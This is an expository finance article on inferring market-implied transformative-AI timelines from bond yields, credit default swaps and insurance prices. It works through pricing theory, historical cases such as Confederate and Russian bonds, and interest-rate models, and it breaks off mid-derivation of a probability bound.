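# Inferring AI timelines from bond, share and insurance prices

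## Prices, discount rates and implied probabilities

Investors pay today for bonds, shares and insurance contracts that will pay out years from now, so the prices depend partly on what investors expect the world to be like by then. Economists sometimes use the prices to infer what investors believed. For example, they have used Confederate bond prices to estimate what chance investors gave the Confederacy of surviving the American Civil War. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed using interest rates in a similar way to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that either raises world economic growth to roughly 30% a year or more, or causes human extinction.

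A market-implied timeline is the probability distribution over the arrival date of transformative AI that a pricing model attributes to investors, given observed prices. Working back from prices to beliefs, called inversion, requires some bond arithmetic, one equation from finance and a careful definition of what counts as transformative AI arriving.

### Bonds, yields and forward rates

A zero-coupon bond makes one payment on a fixed date, its maturity, and nothing before. The buyer earns a return only by paying less than the bond will pay out. The yield is that return as a constant annual rate. For a bond that costs $p$ and pays 1 after $T$ years,

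$$p = \frac{1}{(1+y)^T}, \qquad y = p^{-1/T} - 1.$$

A bond that pays 100 dollars in ten years and costs 82.03 dollars today has a yield of 2%, because 82.03 dollars growing at 2% a year reaches 100 after ten years. If the price drops to 74.41 dollars, the yield rises to 3%. A bond's yield therefore rises whenever its price falls. Most long government bonds also pay interest before they mature, so economists estimate zero-coupon yields, the yields on bonds with a single final payment, by fitting a smooth curve to the prices of many bonds.

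A bond that pays a fixed number of dollars has a nominal yield, while a real yield measures the return in goods. Suppose a nominal bond yields 4.5% a year while consumer prices rise by 2.5% a year. The holder's purchasing power then grows by 1.045/1.025 − 1, or about 1.95% a year. Nobody knows future inflation when buying the bond, so an economist who starts from nominal yields has to estimate what inflation investors expected. Inflation-linked bonds, such as the US Treasury's TIPS, mostly avoid this problem because their payments rise with the consumer price index, so their yields are already real.

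Yields at two maturities together imply a forward rate, the interest rate for a period that starts in the future. Let the ten-year real yield be 2% and the twenty-year real yield 2.5%. An investor who puts 1 into the longer bond has $1.025^{20} = 1.639$ after twenty years; the shorter bond gives $1.02^{10} = 1.219$ after ten. To end up level, the holder of the shorter bond would have to earn

$$\left(\frac{1.639}{1.219}\right)^{1/10} - 1 \approx 3.0\%$$

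a year over the second decade. An investor can lock this rate in now by selling the ten-year bond short and buying twenty-year bonds with the proceeds. For AI timelines the forward rate is useful because a twenty-year yield averages over both decades, while the forward rate concerns the second one alone.

### The pricing equation

Why does a ten-year bond cost 82 dollars and not 60? Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, a textbook chapter, starts from an investor who is deciding whether to buy a little more of an asset. Buying means consuming less now, and the payoff allows more consumption later. The investor goes on buying until the loss and the expected gain are equal:

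$$p_t\,u'(c_t) = E_t\left[\beta\,u'(c_{t+1})\,x_{t+1}\right].$$

Here $c$ is consumption and $x$ is the asset's payoff. The term $u'(c)$ is marginal utility, the benefit from one more unit of consumption, which shrinks as a person gets richer. The number $\beta$, usually a little below one, captures impatience, and $E_t$ is an average over possible futures, weighted by the probabilities the investor holds today. Dividing by $u'(c_t)$ gives the general pricing equation,

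$$p = E(m\,x), \qquad m = \beta\,\frac{u'(c_{t+1})}{u'(c_t)}.$$

The term $m$ is the stochastic discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state, before weighting by that state's probability. It is called "stochastic" because nobody knows in advance which value it will take. It is higher in futures where consumption is scarcer.

A common choice of utility function gives $m = \beta\,(c_{t+1}/c_t)^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. With $\beta = 0.98$ and $\gamma = 2$, an extra unit of consumption next year is worth 0.94 units today if consumption grows by 2%, 1.53 if it falls by a fifth, and 0.245 if it doubles.

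The same $m$ applies to every asset, and this is what makes the equation general. Assets differ in when they pay. Cochrane rewrites the equation as

$$p = \frac{E(x)}{1+r} + \operatorname{cov}(m,x), \qquad 1+r = \frac{1}{E(m)},$$

where $r$ is the risk-free interest rate. The first term is the textbook present value. The covariance raises the price of anything that pays out mainly when people are poor, as insurance does, and lowers the price of anything that pays out mainly when they are rich, as most shares do.

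For a safe bond that pays one unit of consumption, the covariance is zero and the price is $E(m)$. A share price can move because investors expect different profits or because they discount the same profits differently, and the two can't be distinguished from the price alone. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) therefore concentrate on bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. The discount factor over $T$ years, $M_T$, is the product of the one-year discount factors. The $T$-year yield is $E(M_T)^{-1/T} - 1$, so a higher expected discount factor means a lower yield.

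None of this yet ties $m$ to anything an economist can observe. Cochrane describes asset pricing models as different ways of making that connection, and two economists can accept $p = E(mx)$ but disagree about everything that matters for an AI forecast. The equality also assumes that people can trade freely at a single price. Cochrane notes that limits on short selling, or a gap between buying and selling prices, turn it into a set of inequalities, which constrain $m$ less tightly.

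### Risk-neutral probabilities and beliefs

Suppose next year can turn out either bad or good. A claim that pays 1 only in the bad state costs 0.24, and a safe bond that pays 1 in both states costs 0.96. The ratio of the two prices is 0.24/0.96 = 25%, but this need not be the probability that investors assign to the bad state.

That figure is the risk-neutral probability, which equals the investors' belief only if they value money equally in both states. Under the pricing equation, the claim's price is the probability of the bad state times the discount factor in that state, so many pairs of values give a price of 0.24. Each row below fits both prices exactly.

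| Discount factor in the bad state | Discount factor in the good state | Investors' actual probability of the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 1.44 | 50% |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 25% |
| 1.20 | 0.90 | 20% |
| 2.40 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 4.80 | 0.76 | 5% |

If the bad state is a deep recession, the lower rows are the plausible ones. Investors would pay well above the expected payout for money that arrives when they are short of it, just as householders pay more for fire insurance than their expected losses. The probability they actually assign to the recession is then below 25%, though how far below depends on a discount factor that nobody observes.

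*Market-Based Probabilities*, a guide by Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, recommends risk-neutral probabilities to policymakers because they include how valuable resources will be in each future. A government weighing costs now against benefits later wants to count a dollar in a slump for more than a dollar in a boom. But someone who wants to know when investors expect an event needs to remove that valuation.

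With transformative AI, the distortion can run the other way and be very large. Suppose investors see a 50% chance that the economy grows 30% a year for the next ten years and a 50% chance that it grows 2% a year. Assume that consumption grows with the economy and that $\gamma = 1$, a fairly mild setting. With fast growth, people end up almost 14 times richer, so a unit of consumption then is worth about a fourteenth of its value now, before any allowance for impatience. With slow growth, it keeps about 82% of its value. The risk-neutral probability of fast growth is therefore 8%, and an analyst who mistook it for investors' actual belief would underestimate that belief by a factor of six.

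Inferring a probability from prices is even harder for extinction. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the discount factor after extinction should be zero, since no human investor values a payout that arrives when there are no humans. A claim that paid only after extinction would therefore sell for nothing, whether investors thought extinction very unlikely or nearly certain. Andrews and Farboodi add that the discount factor could also fall to zero in a society without scarcity.

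*Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2014) examines a restriction on the discount factor, proposed by the economist Stephen Ross, that is meant to recover investors' beliefs from prices. It attaches a single number to each state of the economy and makes the discount factor between two states depend only on the ratio of their numbers, apart from a constant for the passage of time. With this restriction, a full set of prices yields a unique set of probabilities. But Borovička and colleagues show that these can differ from what investors believe, notably when shocks to the economy are permanent. The restriction requires an economy that returns to an earlier state to value consumption as it did before, apart from the constant for time. A growth explosion that left everyone permanently richer would break that condition, so the method looks badly suited to transformative AI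 in particular.

### Hazard, survival and recovery

The two-state example covers only one date, but AI could arrive in any year. Three terms from the study of default extend the example to many years.

The hazard rate is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The survival probability is the probability that the event has not happened by a given date. If the hazard rate in year $t$ is $\lambda_t$, the survival probability after $T$ years is

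$$S(T) = (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_T).$$

A constant hazard of 2% a year gives a survival probability of 82% after ten years and 67% after twenty. For a bond, "survival" means the borrower has not defaulted, and for AI it means transformative AI has not arrived, whether its arrival would be good or bad.

Recovery value is what a security still pays its holder after the event. It matters because a low price can reflect either a high probability of the event or a large loss if it happens. Suppose investors are indifferent to risk, interest rates are zero, and a one-year bond that is due to pay 100 costs 95. That price is consistent with a 5% chance of default with nothing recovered, a 10% chance with 50 recovered, or a 20% chance with 75 recovered.

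The analogy with default is imperfect for AI, because a growth explosion could make a bond worth less to its holder without reducing its payoff $x$. The government might well pay in full, but the holder would be rich and would value the money less, which lowers $m$. For extinction, it hardly matters whether $x$ or $m$ is set to zero, since no holder would be left to collect.

### Defining the event and its timeline

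Chow and colleagues start from Holden Karnofsky's informal idea of transformative AI as AI that affects the human trajectory at least as profoundly as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No pricing model can use that idea directly, so they define two cases, based on whether the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues goals that match human values. Aligned transformative AI causes world output to grow by more than 30% a year, while unaligned AI causes human extinction. The 30% threshold, which they treat as a rough approximation, comes from Tom Davidson's work on explosive growth and represents a tenfold increase in the growth rate. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

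AI that did most office work and lifted growth to 8% would not meet this definition, nor would a catastrophe that left survivors. Andrews and Farboodi use a looser definition that covers AI with a large and sustained impact on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk. The choice of definition affects what a price can be evidence for. Investors might give explosive growth almost no chance but fully expect AI to make them considerably richer, and that expectation would also affect bond yields.

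Even once the event is defined, a timeline is a probability distribution over dates rather than a single year. Chow and colleagues summarise a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gave transformative AI a median arrival date of 2050, a 10% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 20% chance of not arriving until after 2100. Cotra moved the median to 2040 two years later, so the 2020 figures serve here only to illustrate the shape of the distribution. They imply that the survival probability, the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived, is 90% in 2030, 50% in 2050 and 20% in 2100. If the hazard rate is constant within each period, it is about 1% a year until 2030, 2.9% a year from 2030 to 2050 and 1.8% a year from 2050 to 2100.

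The median alone would leave out most of this distribution, and bonds of different maturities respond to different parts of it. Only a tenth of the probability fell before 2030, when a ten-year bond bought in 2020 would have matured, so its price could give very little information about whether the median was 2050 or 2080. A thirty-year bond would have covered half of the distribution, and the forward rates between the two maturities would have given information about the years from 2030 to 2050.

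### One equation, several unknowns

An inversion for AI therefore starts from $p = E(mx)$ with a known price and, for a safe bond, a known payoff, and tries to solve for the probabilities in $E$. But the discount factor $m$ is also unknown. It depends on how rich people would be after transformative AI, how much they would then value extra consumption, how impatient they are and what they expect of the economy if AI never transforms it. Borovička and colleagues count the unknowns for an economy that moves between $n$ states. Even an analyst who could see a price for every possible move would have only $n^2$ prices from which to find $n(n-1)$ free probabilities and $n^2$ discount factors. With two states, that is four prices for six unknowns. The analyst has to fill the gap with a theory of how people value consumption, a historical record or an assumption. The belief sought is identified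 only if the observed prices are compatible with a single value of it; otherwise they are compatible with a range of values, and the analyst's assumptions determine which one is chosen.

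## How a survival probability is recovered from bond prices

A few fairly defensible assumptions are enough to infer investors' beliefs from Confederate bond prices. *Victory or Repudiation?* (Weidenmier and Oosterlinck, 2007) infers investors' view of the South's chances from bonds that traded in Amsterdam, which promised 8% annual interest in gold and ran for 10 to 20 years. Buyers in the South might have held war bonds out of patriotism. They could buy only bonds that paid in a paper currency that was losing value, so a low price could have reflected expected inflation as easily as expected defeat, whereas the Amsterdam bonds paid in gold. The Confederacy also sold bonds in London, but holders could exchange those for cotton, and the value of that option depended on the odds of getting a ship through the Union blockade.

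### Reducing many unknowns to one

The calculation starts from a formula in Merrick (1999), *Crisis Dynamics of Implied Default Recovery Ratios*, a study of Russian and Argentine debt. For a bond that pays interest $C$ each period and its face value $F$ at date $N$, the price is

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{N} P_t f_t C + P_N f_N F + \sum_{t=1}^{N} (P_{t-1}-P_t)\, f_t R.$$

Here $P_t$ is the survival probability at date $t$, $f_t$ is the price today of a riskless payment of 1 at that date, and $R$ is the recovery value. The first sum is the value of the interest payments (coupons), and the middle term is the value of the final repayment. The last sum is the value of what the holder recovers after a default, since $P_{t-1}-P_t$ is the probability of default in period $t$.

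A ten-year bond with annual interest has ten survival probabilities and one recovery value, but only one price. To identify the belief, Weidenmier and Oosterlinck impose two restrictions. They assume that the Confederacy repays if and only if it wins the war, and that bondholders get nothing if it loses, so $R = 0$. They also give every payment the same probability $p$, whatever its date. The formula then shrinks to

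$$V = p\,B, \qquad B = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{C}{(1+y)^t} + \frac{F}{(1+y)^N}, \qquad p = \frac{V}{B}.$$

$B$ is what the same promised payments would be worth if the borrower were certain to make them. Weidenmier and Oosterlinck use the yield on consols, British government bonds with no maturity date, as the riskless rate $y$.

### The 42% estimate

Consols yielded about 3.25% in the early 1860s. At that rate, ten yearly payments of 8 are worth 67.4 and a payment of 100 after ten years is worth 72.6, so $B$ is 140. With a price of 60, the probability of victory is 60/140, or 43%. A 3% yield would make the probability 42%, the figure Weidenmier and Oosterlinck report for the period before the Union victories at Gettysburg and Vicksburg in July 1863.

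The price of 60 was an offer price from December 1862 and January 1863, when some British holders were reselling bonds they had bought privately from the Confederate government. Nobody had traded the bonds in Amsterdam at that price, and quotations there began only on 1 August 1863, at 47. The best-known number in the study therefore comes from outside its main data and dates from about six months before the battles.

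Raising the riskless rate from 3% to 4% moves the estimate only from 42% to 45%, which is reassuring because consols were an imperfect benchmark. Odlyzko found in *Economically irrational pricing of nineteenth-century British government bonds* that, for decades at a time, consols cost noticeably more than other British government bonds with the same interest and guarantee. The assumed maturity has a larger effect. Dutch newspapers printed one price for bonds of several maturities, and Weidenmier and Oosterlinck assumed the shortest, ten years, to get an upper bound on the probability. Assuming twenty years raises $B$ to 169, and the same price then gives a probability of 35%.

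The first Amsterdam price, 47, implied a 34% chance of victory. By late September the price had dropped to 31, implying about 22%, and by the end of the year the estimate was near 15%. It recovered briefly in July 1864, from 7% to 11%, after news of Southern successes in Virginia, but was down to about 6% on the eve of that year's presidential election. Some historians think the election gave the South a real chance, because George McClellan was running against Lincoln on a peace platform. If so, investors in Amsterdam gave it little weight. The largest weekly drop, five percentage points, came with news of the defeat at Chattanooga. Several other large moves followed diplomatic news, such as the expulsion of British consuls from Richmond, the Confederate capital.

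Weidenmier and Oosterlinck also tried relaxing their assumptions about repayment. A victorious Confederacy might have paid less than it owed (a haircut), as Mississippi and Louisiana had defaulted on their debts in the 1840s, or suspended interest for some years (a moratorium). They found that a haircut of 10% or 20%, or a five-year moratorium, had little effect on their estimates. That is broadly true for 1864, but less so for the 42% chance of victory implied by a price of 60. That estimate rises to 54% if investors expected a 20% cut in every payment, and to 58% if they expected to lose five years of interest for good. At a price of 10, the same two changes raise the estimate only from 7% to 9% or 10%.

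An expected bailout works in the opposite direction. If investors thought the United States would pay 10 per 100 of face value soon after a Southern defeat, a price of 60 would imply a 38% chance of victory. A price of 10 would imply no chance, since the bailout alone would account for it. Weidenmier and Oosterlinck found no sign in the Dutch financial press that investors expected a bailout. By May 1865 the bonds were trading for less than one gold dollar per hundred, so by then, at least, hardly any investors expected one.

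### When default might happen

Giving every payment the same probability suits a war that will soon be settled much better than a danger that persists from year to year. If investors had instead expected a constant yearly hazard of Confederate collapse over the life of the bond, the price of 60 would imply a hazard of 11.3% a year, with survival probabilities of 89% after one year, 55% after five and 30% after ten. Both calculations fit the price exactly, so a single price cannot show which of them investors had in mind.

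Hallwood (2017), in *Comment*, raises this problem about another Civil War inference, from the prices of enslaved people in New Orleans. The economists Calomiris and Pritchett had argued that if slaveholders feared emancipation without compensation, the prices of children should have fallen more than those of adults, because more of a child's expected earnings lay in the distant future. Prices fell sharply in 1861, but not in that pattern, so they concluded that fear of emancipation was not the cause. Hallwood replies that the pattern should appear only if slaveholders thought emancipation might be decades away. If they expected a short war to settle the matter, prices at all ages would have fallen by similar proportions. Hallwood leaves open what slaveholders expected and calls for more historical research, because their expectations cannot be determined from the pricing formula.

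### Credit default swaps and the survival curve

Today an economist could often start from credit default swaps, which are insurance on bonds. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Investors trade swaps on companies, including some in the AI business, and on governments, including the US government.

A seller who insures 100 of debt at a spread of 300 basis points collects 3 a year. If the hazard rate is $\lambda$ and the bondholder recovers a fraction $R$ of the face value, the seller can expect to pay out $100\,\lambda(1-R)$ a year. Competition should bring the two amounts close together, which gives

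$$\lambda \approx \frac{s}{1-R},$$

where $s$ is the spread. *CDS Spreads and Default Probabilities*, a textbook appendix, derives this rule for short contracts. With a recovery of 40%, a spread of 300 basis points implies a hazard rate of 5% a year and a five-year survival probability of 77%. With no recovery, the same spread implies 3% a year and 86%.

Swaps of several maturities show how the risk of default changes over time. In the made-up example below, recovery is 40% and each spread reflects the average hazard rate up to that maturity.

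| Maturity | Spread in basis points | Average hazard rate | Survival probability | Yearly hazard rate since the previous maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 120 | 2% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 years | 180 | 3% | 91.3% | 3.5% |
| 5 years | 240 | 4% | 81.5% | 5.5% |

The last column works like a forward rate because it covers only the years between two maturities. If the five-year spread were also 180 basis points, investors would expect the same annual danger in years four and five as in the first three.

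### Separating default from recovery

The swap formula still needs a recovery value. For American companies, analysts can take one from a long record of past defaults, but no such record existed for governments like Russia's. Merrick instead estimated recovery from bond prices around the time of Russia's August 1998 default on its rouble debt. Russia and Argentina each had five dollar-denominated bonds of different maturities on the market. A default on any one of a country's five bonds would have triggered default on the rest, so all five shared one survival curve and, Merrick assumed, one recovery value, $R$. Merrick modelled the curve as $P_t = (1-\alpha-\beta t)^t$ and, for each day, searched for the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $R$ that best fit all five prices.

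Two simplified bonds show why this can work. Suppose interest is zero and a borrower's one-year bond costs 90 and its two-year bond 82, each promising a single payment of 100. A constant hazard rate of 20% with a recovery of 50 gives those prices. A hazard rate of 10% with no recovery also gives 90 for the one-year bond, but 81 for the two-year bond. The two explanations can therefore be distinguished by the two-year price, though only by a single point. Real prices in a crisis are less precise than that. Merrick notes that the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices widened steeply in 1998, and an earlier draft of the study, which did not force recovery to be positive, produced negative recovery values for two weeks that October.

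| | Recovery before 17 August 1998 | Recovery after | Five-year survival before | Five-year survival after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 27% | 10% | 32% | 3% |
| Argentina | 51% | 49% | 71% | 43% |

These are Merrick's averages. Between mid-August and mid-October, Russia's estimated chance of paying rose while its bond prices kept falling, because investors expected to recover less and less. An analyst who assumed a fixed recovery value would have thought default was becoming more likely. In Argentina, the estimated chance that the country would still be paying in five years fell from 75% at the start of August to an average of 21% in early September, but a steady recovery value kept bond prices fairly high and hid how frightened investors were. In the Argentine crisis of late 2001, however, expected recovery fell from 39% to 21% in about two months, according to Sosa Navarro's *Default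 Recovery Rates and Implied Default Probability Estimations*, which used the same method.

### Does risk aversion matter?

Merrick describes these probabilities as risk-neutral. Weidenmier and Oosterlinck treat theirs as investors' beliefs, arguing that a holder could hedge by buying long-term Union bonds, which also traded in Amsterdam. But treating a risk-neutral probability as a belief requires assuming that investors were indifferent to the risk. Being able to hedge a risk only helps to fix its price, and does not show that investors were indifferent to it.

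They add that studies which drop the assumption generally find little change in default probabilities, and cite Hull, Predescu and White, *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums*. But that paper finds that, for a seven-year bond with an A credit rating, the default probability implied by the price is almost ten times the one calculated from historical defaults. Some of the gap may be compensation for holding bonds that are hard to sell, but an analyst who used the implied figure as a forecast would greatly overestimate the chance of default.

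The Confederate case has a better defence. Companies tend to default in recessions, when investors are already short of money and losses hurt more, but it is hard to see why a Southern defeat would have left Dutch investors generally poor. Their stake also seems to have been small, since the surviving letters of Confederate agents record sales in Amsterdam of at least 63,000 gold dollars. The discount factor was therefore probably much the same after victory as after defeat, and the risk-neutral probability was probably close to what investors believed. If they had instead valued money 1.5 times as highly after a defeat, a risk-neutral probability of 42% would correspond to a believed chance of victory of 52%. Weidenmier and Oosterlinck suspect that the people still buying at very low prices late in the war enjoyed a gamble, in which case the risk-neutral probability would have overstated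 their belief.

### China, Spain and Russia

Mitchener, Oosterlinck and colleagues (2015), in *Victory or repudiation?*, extended the method to two more civil wars. From Chinese government bonds they concluded that investors were predicting a Communist victory three years before it happened. In Spain, as soon as France declared that it would send troops, investors put the chance that Ferdinand VII would return to power and repudiate the debt at more than 50%. The Confederacy's estimated chance of victory never rose much above 40%.

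*Turning Points in the Chinese Civil War*, which searches for abrupt shifts in the London prices of Chinese bonds, makes the Chinese result look less firm. It finds that as late as spring 1947, about two years before the war ended, investors still saw a reasonable chance of a Nationalist victory or a peace agreement. None of these wars can test the probabilities themselves, because a 42% chance of victory is compatible with defeat, and three wars are too few to show whether events priced at 42% happen about 42% of the time.

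Russian bonds show how the method fails when one of the restrictions is wrong. On 8 February 1918 the Soviet government repudiated all Tsarist government bonds. *Why Do Investors Still Hope?* (Oosterlinck 2004) follows the price in Paris of a Russian bond issued in 1906. The day after the repudiation, the bond traded at 55% of face value. It never fell below 45% in the following two years, and reached 62.5% in October 1919. If a safe bond with the same 5% interest would have been worth its face value, the Confederate formula converts the 55% price into a 55% chance that the Soviet government would fall and its successor would pay.

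French investors had other reasons to hold on. Their government had encouraged the sale of Russian bonds to the public, had paid the interest due in early 1918 itself, and in the nineteenth century had reimbursed about half of what French citizens lost on repudiated Mexican debt. New states such as Poland might also have taken over a share of the Russian debt. Investors therefore expected to recover well above zero even if the Soviets won, and it is impossible to tell from the price alone how much of it came from the civil war and how much from hopes of a bailout. The general bailout never came. Economists call this a peso problem, in which prices reflect an event that investors reasonably think possible but that does not happen during the period studied. Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane (2006), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, reached the same explanation with a statistical model that separates shocks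 to the French market from news about the repudiation. Thin trading may also explain part of the puzzle, since hardly anyone bought or sold for months at a time.

### What made the Confederate case work

The comparison suggests five conditions for recovering a belief about an event from a bond price.

- The contract has to stop paying because of the event. The Confederate bonds lost their only debtor when the South lost the war, whereas holders of Russian bonds could look to several other governments.
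- The analyst has to know what the holder is left with afterwards, or be able to estimate it from other bonds. Zero was a good guess in Amsterdam.
- The discount rate has to come from outside, from an asset that the event does not affect. Consols met this condition only roughly. When Confederate soldiers raided a town in Vermont from Canada in 1864, people briefly feared war between Britain and the Union, which would probably have moved British yields and Southern prospects together.
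- The holders have to outlive the event and have a use for money whichever way it goes. Dutch investors could expect to be around to spend their gains or regret their losses.
- People have to trade the bond regularly. An Amsterdam newspaper printed almost 500 prices for the Confederate bonds in less than two years, while in December 1917 a French one reported that sellers of Russian bonds could find no buyers.

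Transformative AI conflicts most directly with the conditions on the discount rate and the bondholders, because a growth explosion would change the risk-free interest rate and extinction would leave no one to hold the bonds.

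## Writing the same equation for AI and real bond yields

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look for evidence of transformative AI in the discount rate and the bondholders, the two places where the Confederate method fails. In a January 2023 post, they argued that people would have little use for money after an extinction or a growth explosion, so investors who expected either would pay less for long-dated bonds and real yields would be high. The post became a paper that November, and a June 2026 revision is titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

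### The smoothing rule

The derivation starts from $p = E(m)$, the price of a safe bond. Suppose that humanity survives the coming year with probability $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the extinction hazard, and that the discount factor is zero if it does not. If people survive, the discount factor takes its usual form, $\beta(c_1/c_0)^{-\gamma}$. Write impatience as $\beta = e^{-\rho}$, and let the logarithm of consumption growth follow a bell curve with mean $g$ and variance $v$. The average of $(c_1/c_0)^{-\gamma}$ is then $e^{-\gamma g + \gamma^2 v/2}$, and the price and the real interest rate are

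$$p = e^{-(\rho + h + \gamma g - \frac{1}{2}\gamma^2 v)}, \qquad r = \rho + h + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 v.$$

The rate $r$ is continuously compounded, so a bond paying 1 after $T$ years costs $e^{-rT}$. At ordinary levels this makes little difference, since an annual yield of 2% is 1.98% when continuously compounded. Without uncertainty, the equation's last term disappears, leaving what economists call the Ramsey rule.

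Impatience, $\rho$, is the return people would demand even if they were certain to be alive and no richer. Chow and colleagues set it at 1% a year.

The extinction hazard, $h$, has the same effect as extra impatience. In an example from the post, people believe that humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year and otherwise expect their incomes to stay the same. At an interest rate of zero, a person who borrows 10 dollars expects to repay only 5, so everyone wants to borrow and nobody wants to lend. Borrowing and lending balance only at a rate of 100%, when the borrower owes 20 dollars and has a 50% chance of being alive to repay it.

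Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, so they turned to studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings suggest that people save and invest more when they expect to live longer, but they give little indication of how large the effect would be in a bond market. A dying person can also still leave money to children, which is not possible in an extinction.

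The growth term, $\gamma g$, exists because people want to smooth consumption over time. If they expect to be much richer later, they want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less or borrow. Today's supply of goods is limited, so they cannot all do this, and the interest rate rises until they are content to wait. With $\gamma = 1$ and impatience of 1%, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The real rates that Chow and colleagues collected from several rich countries never went above 5%.

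Economists disagree about the size of $\gamma$. Chow and colleagues report that economists usually choose values equivalent to a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 5. With that range, if investors were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30%, the real rate would rise by between 14 and 140 percentage points. In this formula, $\gamma$ measures both how much people dislike uneven consumption over time and how much they dislike risk. More general models use a separate number for each, and the growth term then depends on the first.

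The final term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 v$, lowers the rate because people save more when the future is uncertain. The term is tiny for ordinary fluctuations. If annual consumption growth has a standard deviation of 2 points and $\gamma = 1$, it lowers the rate by 0.02 points. It matters much more when people are unsure about the growth rate for decades to come, because the error compounds. In a version by Andrews and Farboodi, investors are unsure of a permanent growth rate, and the term grows in proportion to the horizon. If that growth rate has a standard deviation of 3 points, the term lowers a one-year rate by 0.05 points and a 30-year yield by 1.35 points.

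This could hide a good deal of optimism. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calibrates a model in which expected long-run growth is about 7% a year but very risky. The growth term alone would raise the riskless rate by several percentage points, but in the model the rate rises by only about half a point.

Precaution also means that a catastrophe with survivors moves the interest rate in the opposite direction from extinction. A 1% annual chance of extinction adds one percentage point to the rate. If bonds would still pay after a disaster that halved everyone's consumption, a 1% annual chance of that disaster subtracts about one point when $\gamma = 1$ and about three when $\gamma = 2$, because survivors would badly need the money. If investors feared both, the two effects could cancel and leave the yield unchanged.

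### How general is the rule?

Chow and colleagues check whether the rule holds in other standard models. If people face personal income risks and cannot borrow freely, the real rate is lower, but in the benchmark case it rises by just as much for each extra percentage point of growth. The same is true in a simple overlapping-generations model.

They also describe two cases in which growth has no effect on the rate. In one, people care only about their consumption relative to everyone else's, so a boom that enriches everyone equally doesn't make them value an extra dollar less. In the other, new products keep appearing, so extra money stays just as useful however rich people become. The prospect of extinction would still raise the rate in both cases, so a low real yield would be evidence against expected extinction but would give no information about expected growth. In some models, the rate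 falls when growth speeds up. In one by Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI speeds up growth while the riskless rate falls to near zero.

### From a hazard rate to a yield

Putting investors' average growth forecast into the Ramsey rule badly overstates the effect of a modest chance of explosive growth on yields. Suppose transformative AI arrives with a constant hazard of 1.5% a year and raises growth by 28 percentage points, from 2% to 30%. The probability of arrival within 30 years is 36%, and expected growth over the period averages about 5.5 points more than it would without AI. With $\gamma = 1$, the Ramsey rule would add all 5.5 points to the 30-year yield, while the pricing equation adds only about 1.3.

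To see why, let $b$ be the baseline rate, the real yield that would prevail if investors gave transformative AI no chance. Assume that as long as AI has not arrived, people value consumption just as they would in that baseline world. Let $Q$ be the bond's price as a fraction of its baseline price, $e^{-bT}$, so that the yield is

$$y = b - \frac{\ln Q}{T}.$$

If AI's arrival means extinction, the bond is worth its baseline price when AI has not arrived by year $T$ and nothing otherwise. So $Q = e^{-hT}$ and $y = b + h$. A hazard of 1.5% a year adds exactly 1.5 percentage points to the yield at every maturity.

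If arrival instead raises growth by $\Delta$, the price has a second part. When AI arrives in year $s$, people enjoy $T-s$ years of extra growth before the bond pays. The payment then keeps a fraction $e^{-\gamma\Delta(T-s)}$ of its baseline value. Adding up all the possible arrival dates gives

$$Q = e^{-hT} + \int_0^T h e^{-hs}\, e^{-\gamma\Delta(T-s)}\,ds = e^{-hT} + \frac{h}{\gamma\Delta - h}\left(e^{-hT} - e^{-\gamma\Delta T}\right).$$

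With $h = 0.015$, $\Delta = 0.28$, $\gamma = 1$ and $T = 30$, the first part is 0.638 and the second is 0.036. Their sum is 0.674, so the yield is 1.32 percentage points above the baseline.

Investors in this example think AI has a 36% chance of arriving before the bond matures, but the scenarios where it does account for only about 5% of the bond's price. Nearly three quarters of that 5% comes from scenarios where AI arrives in the last five years before the bond matures, too late for people to become very rich by then. Once investors expect to be so rich after AI arrives that they care little about the payment, expecting to be even richer hardly changes what they will pay for the bond.

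The table applies the formula to other outcomes with the same 1.5% hazard and 30-year maturity. The middle column gives the average fraction of its baseline value that the payment keeps if AI arrives.

| What happens after arrival | Value kept by the payment | Rise in the 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0% | 1.50 points |
| 30% growth, $\gamma = 2$ | 5% | 1.41 points |
| 30% growth, $\gamma = 1$ | 10% | 1.32 points |
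| 30% growth, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 21% | 1.13 points |
| 8% growth, $\gamma = 1$ | 43% | 0.76 points |

The dispute over $\gamma$ matters much less than the Ramsey rule suggests. If investors were certain of 30% growth, raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 2 would quadruple the effect of that growth on the yield. When the arrival date is uncertain, the same change moves the yield by less than 0.3 percentage points. What happens after arrival matters more. An AI boom with 8% growth, too slow to count as transformative here, has only about half the effect of extinction on the yield.

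### A bound on the probability of arrival

The calculation so far assumed a constant hazard and a particular growth rate after arrival. An analyst can drop both assumptions and still learn something. The part of the price that comes from worlds with AI cannot be negative, so $Q$ is at least as large as the probability that AI has not arrived by year $T$. Since $Q = e^{-(y-b)T}$,

$$P(\text{arrival by } T) \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-(y-b)T}.$$

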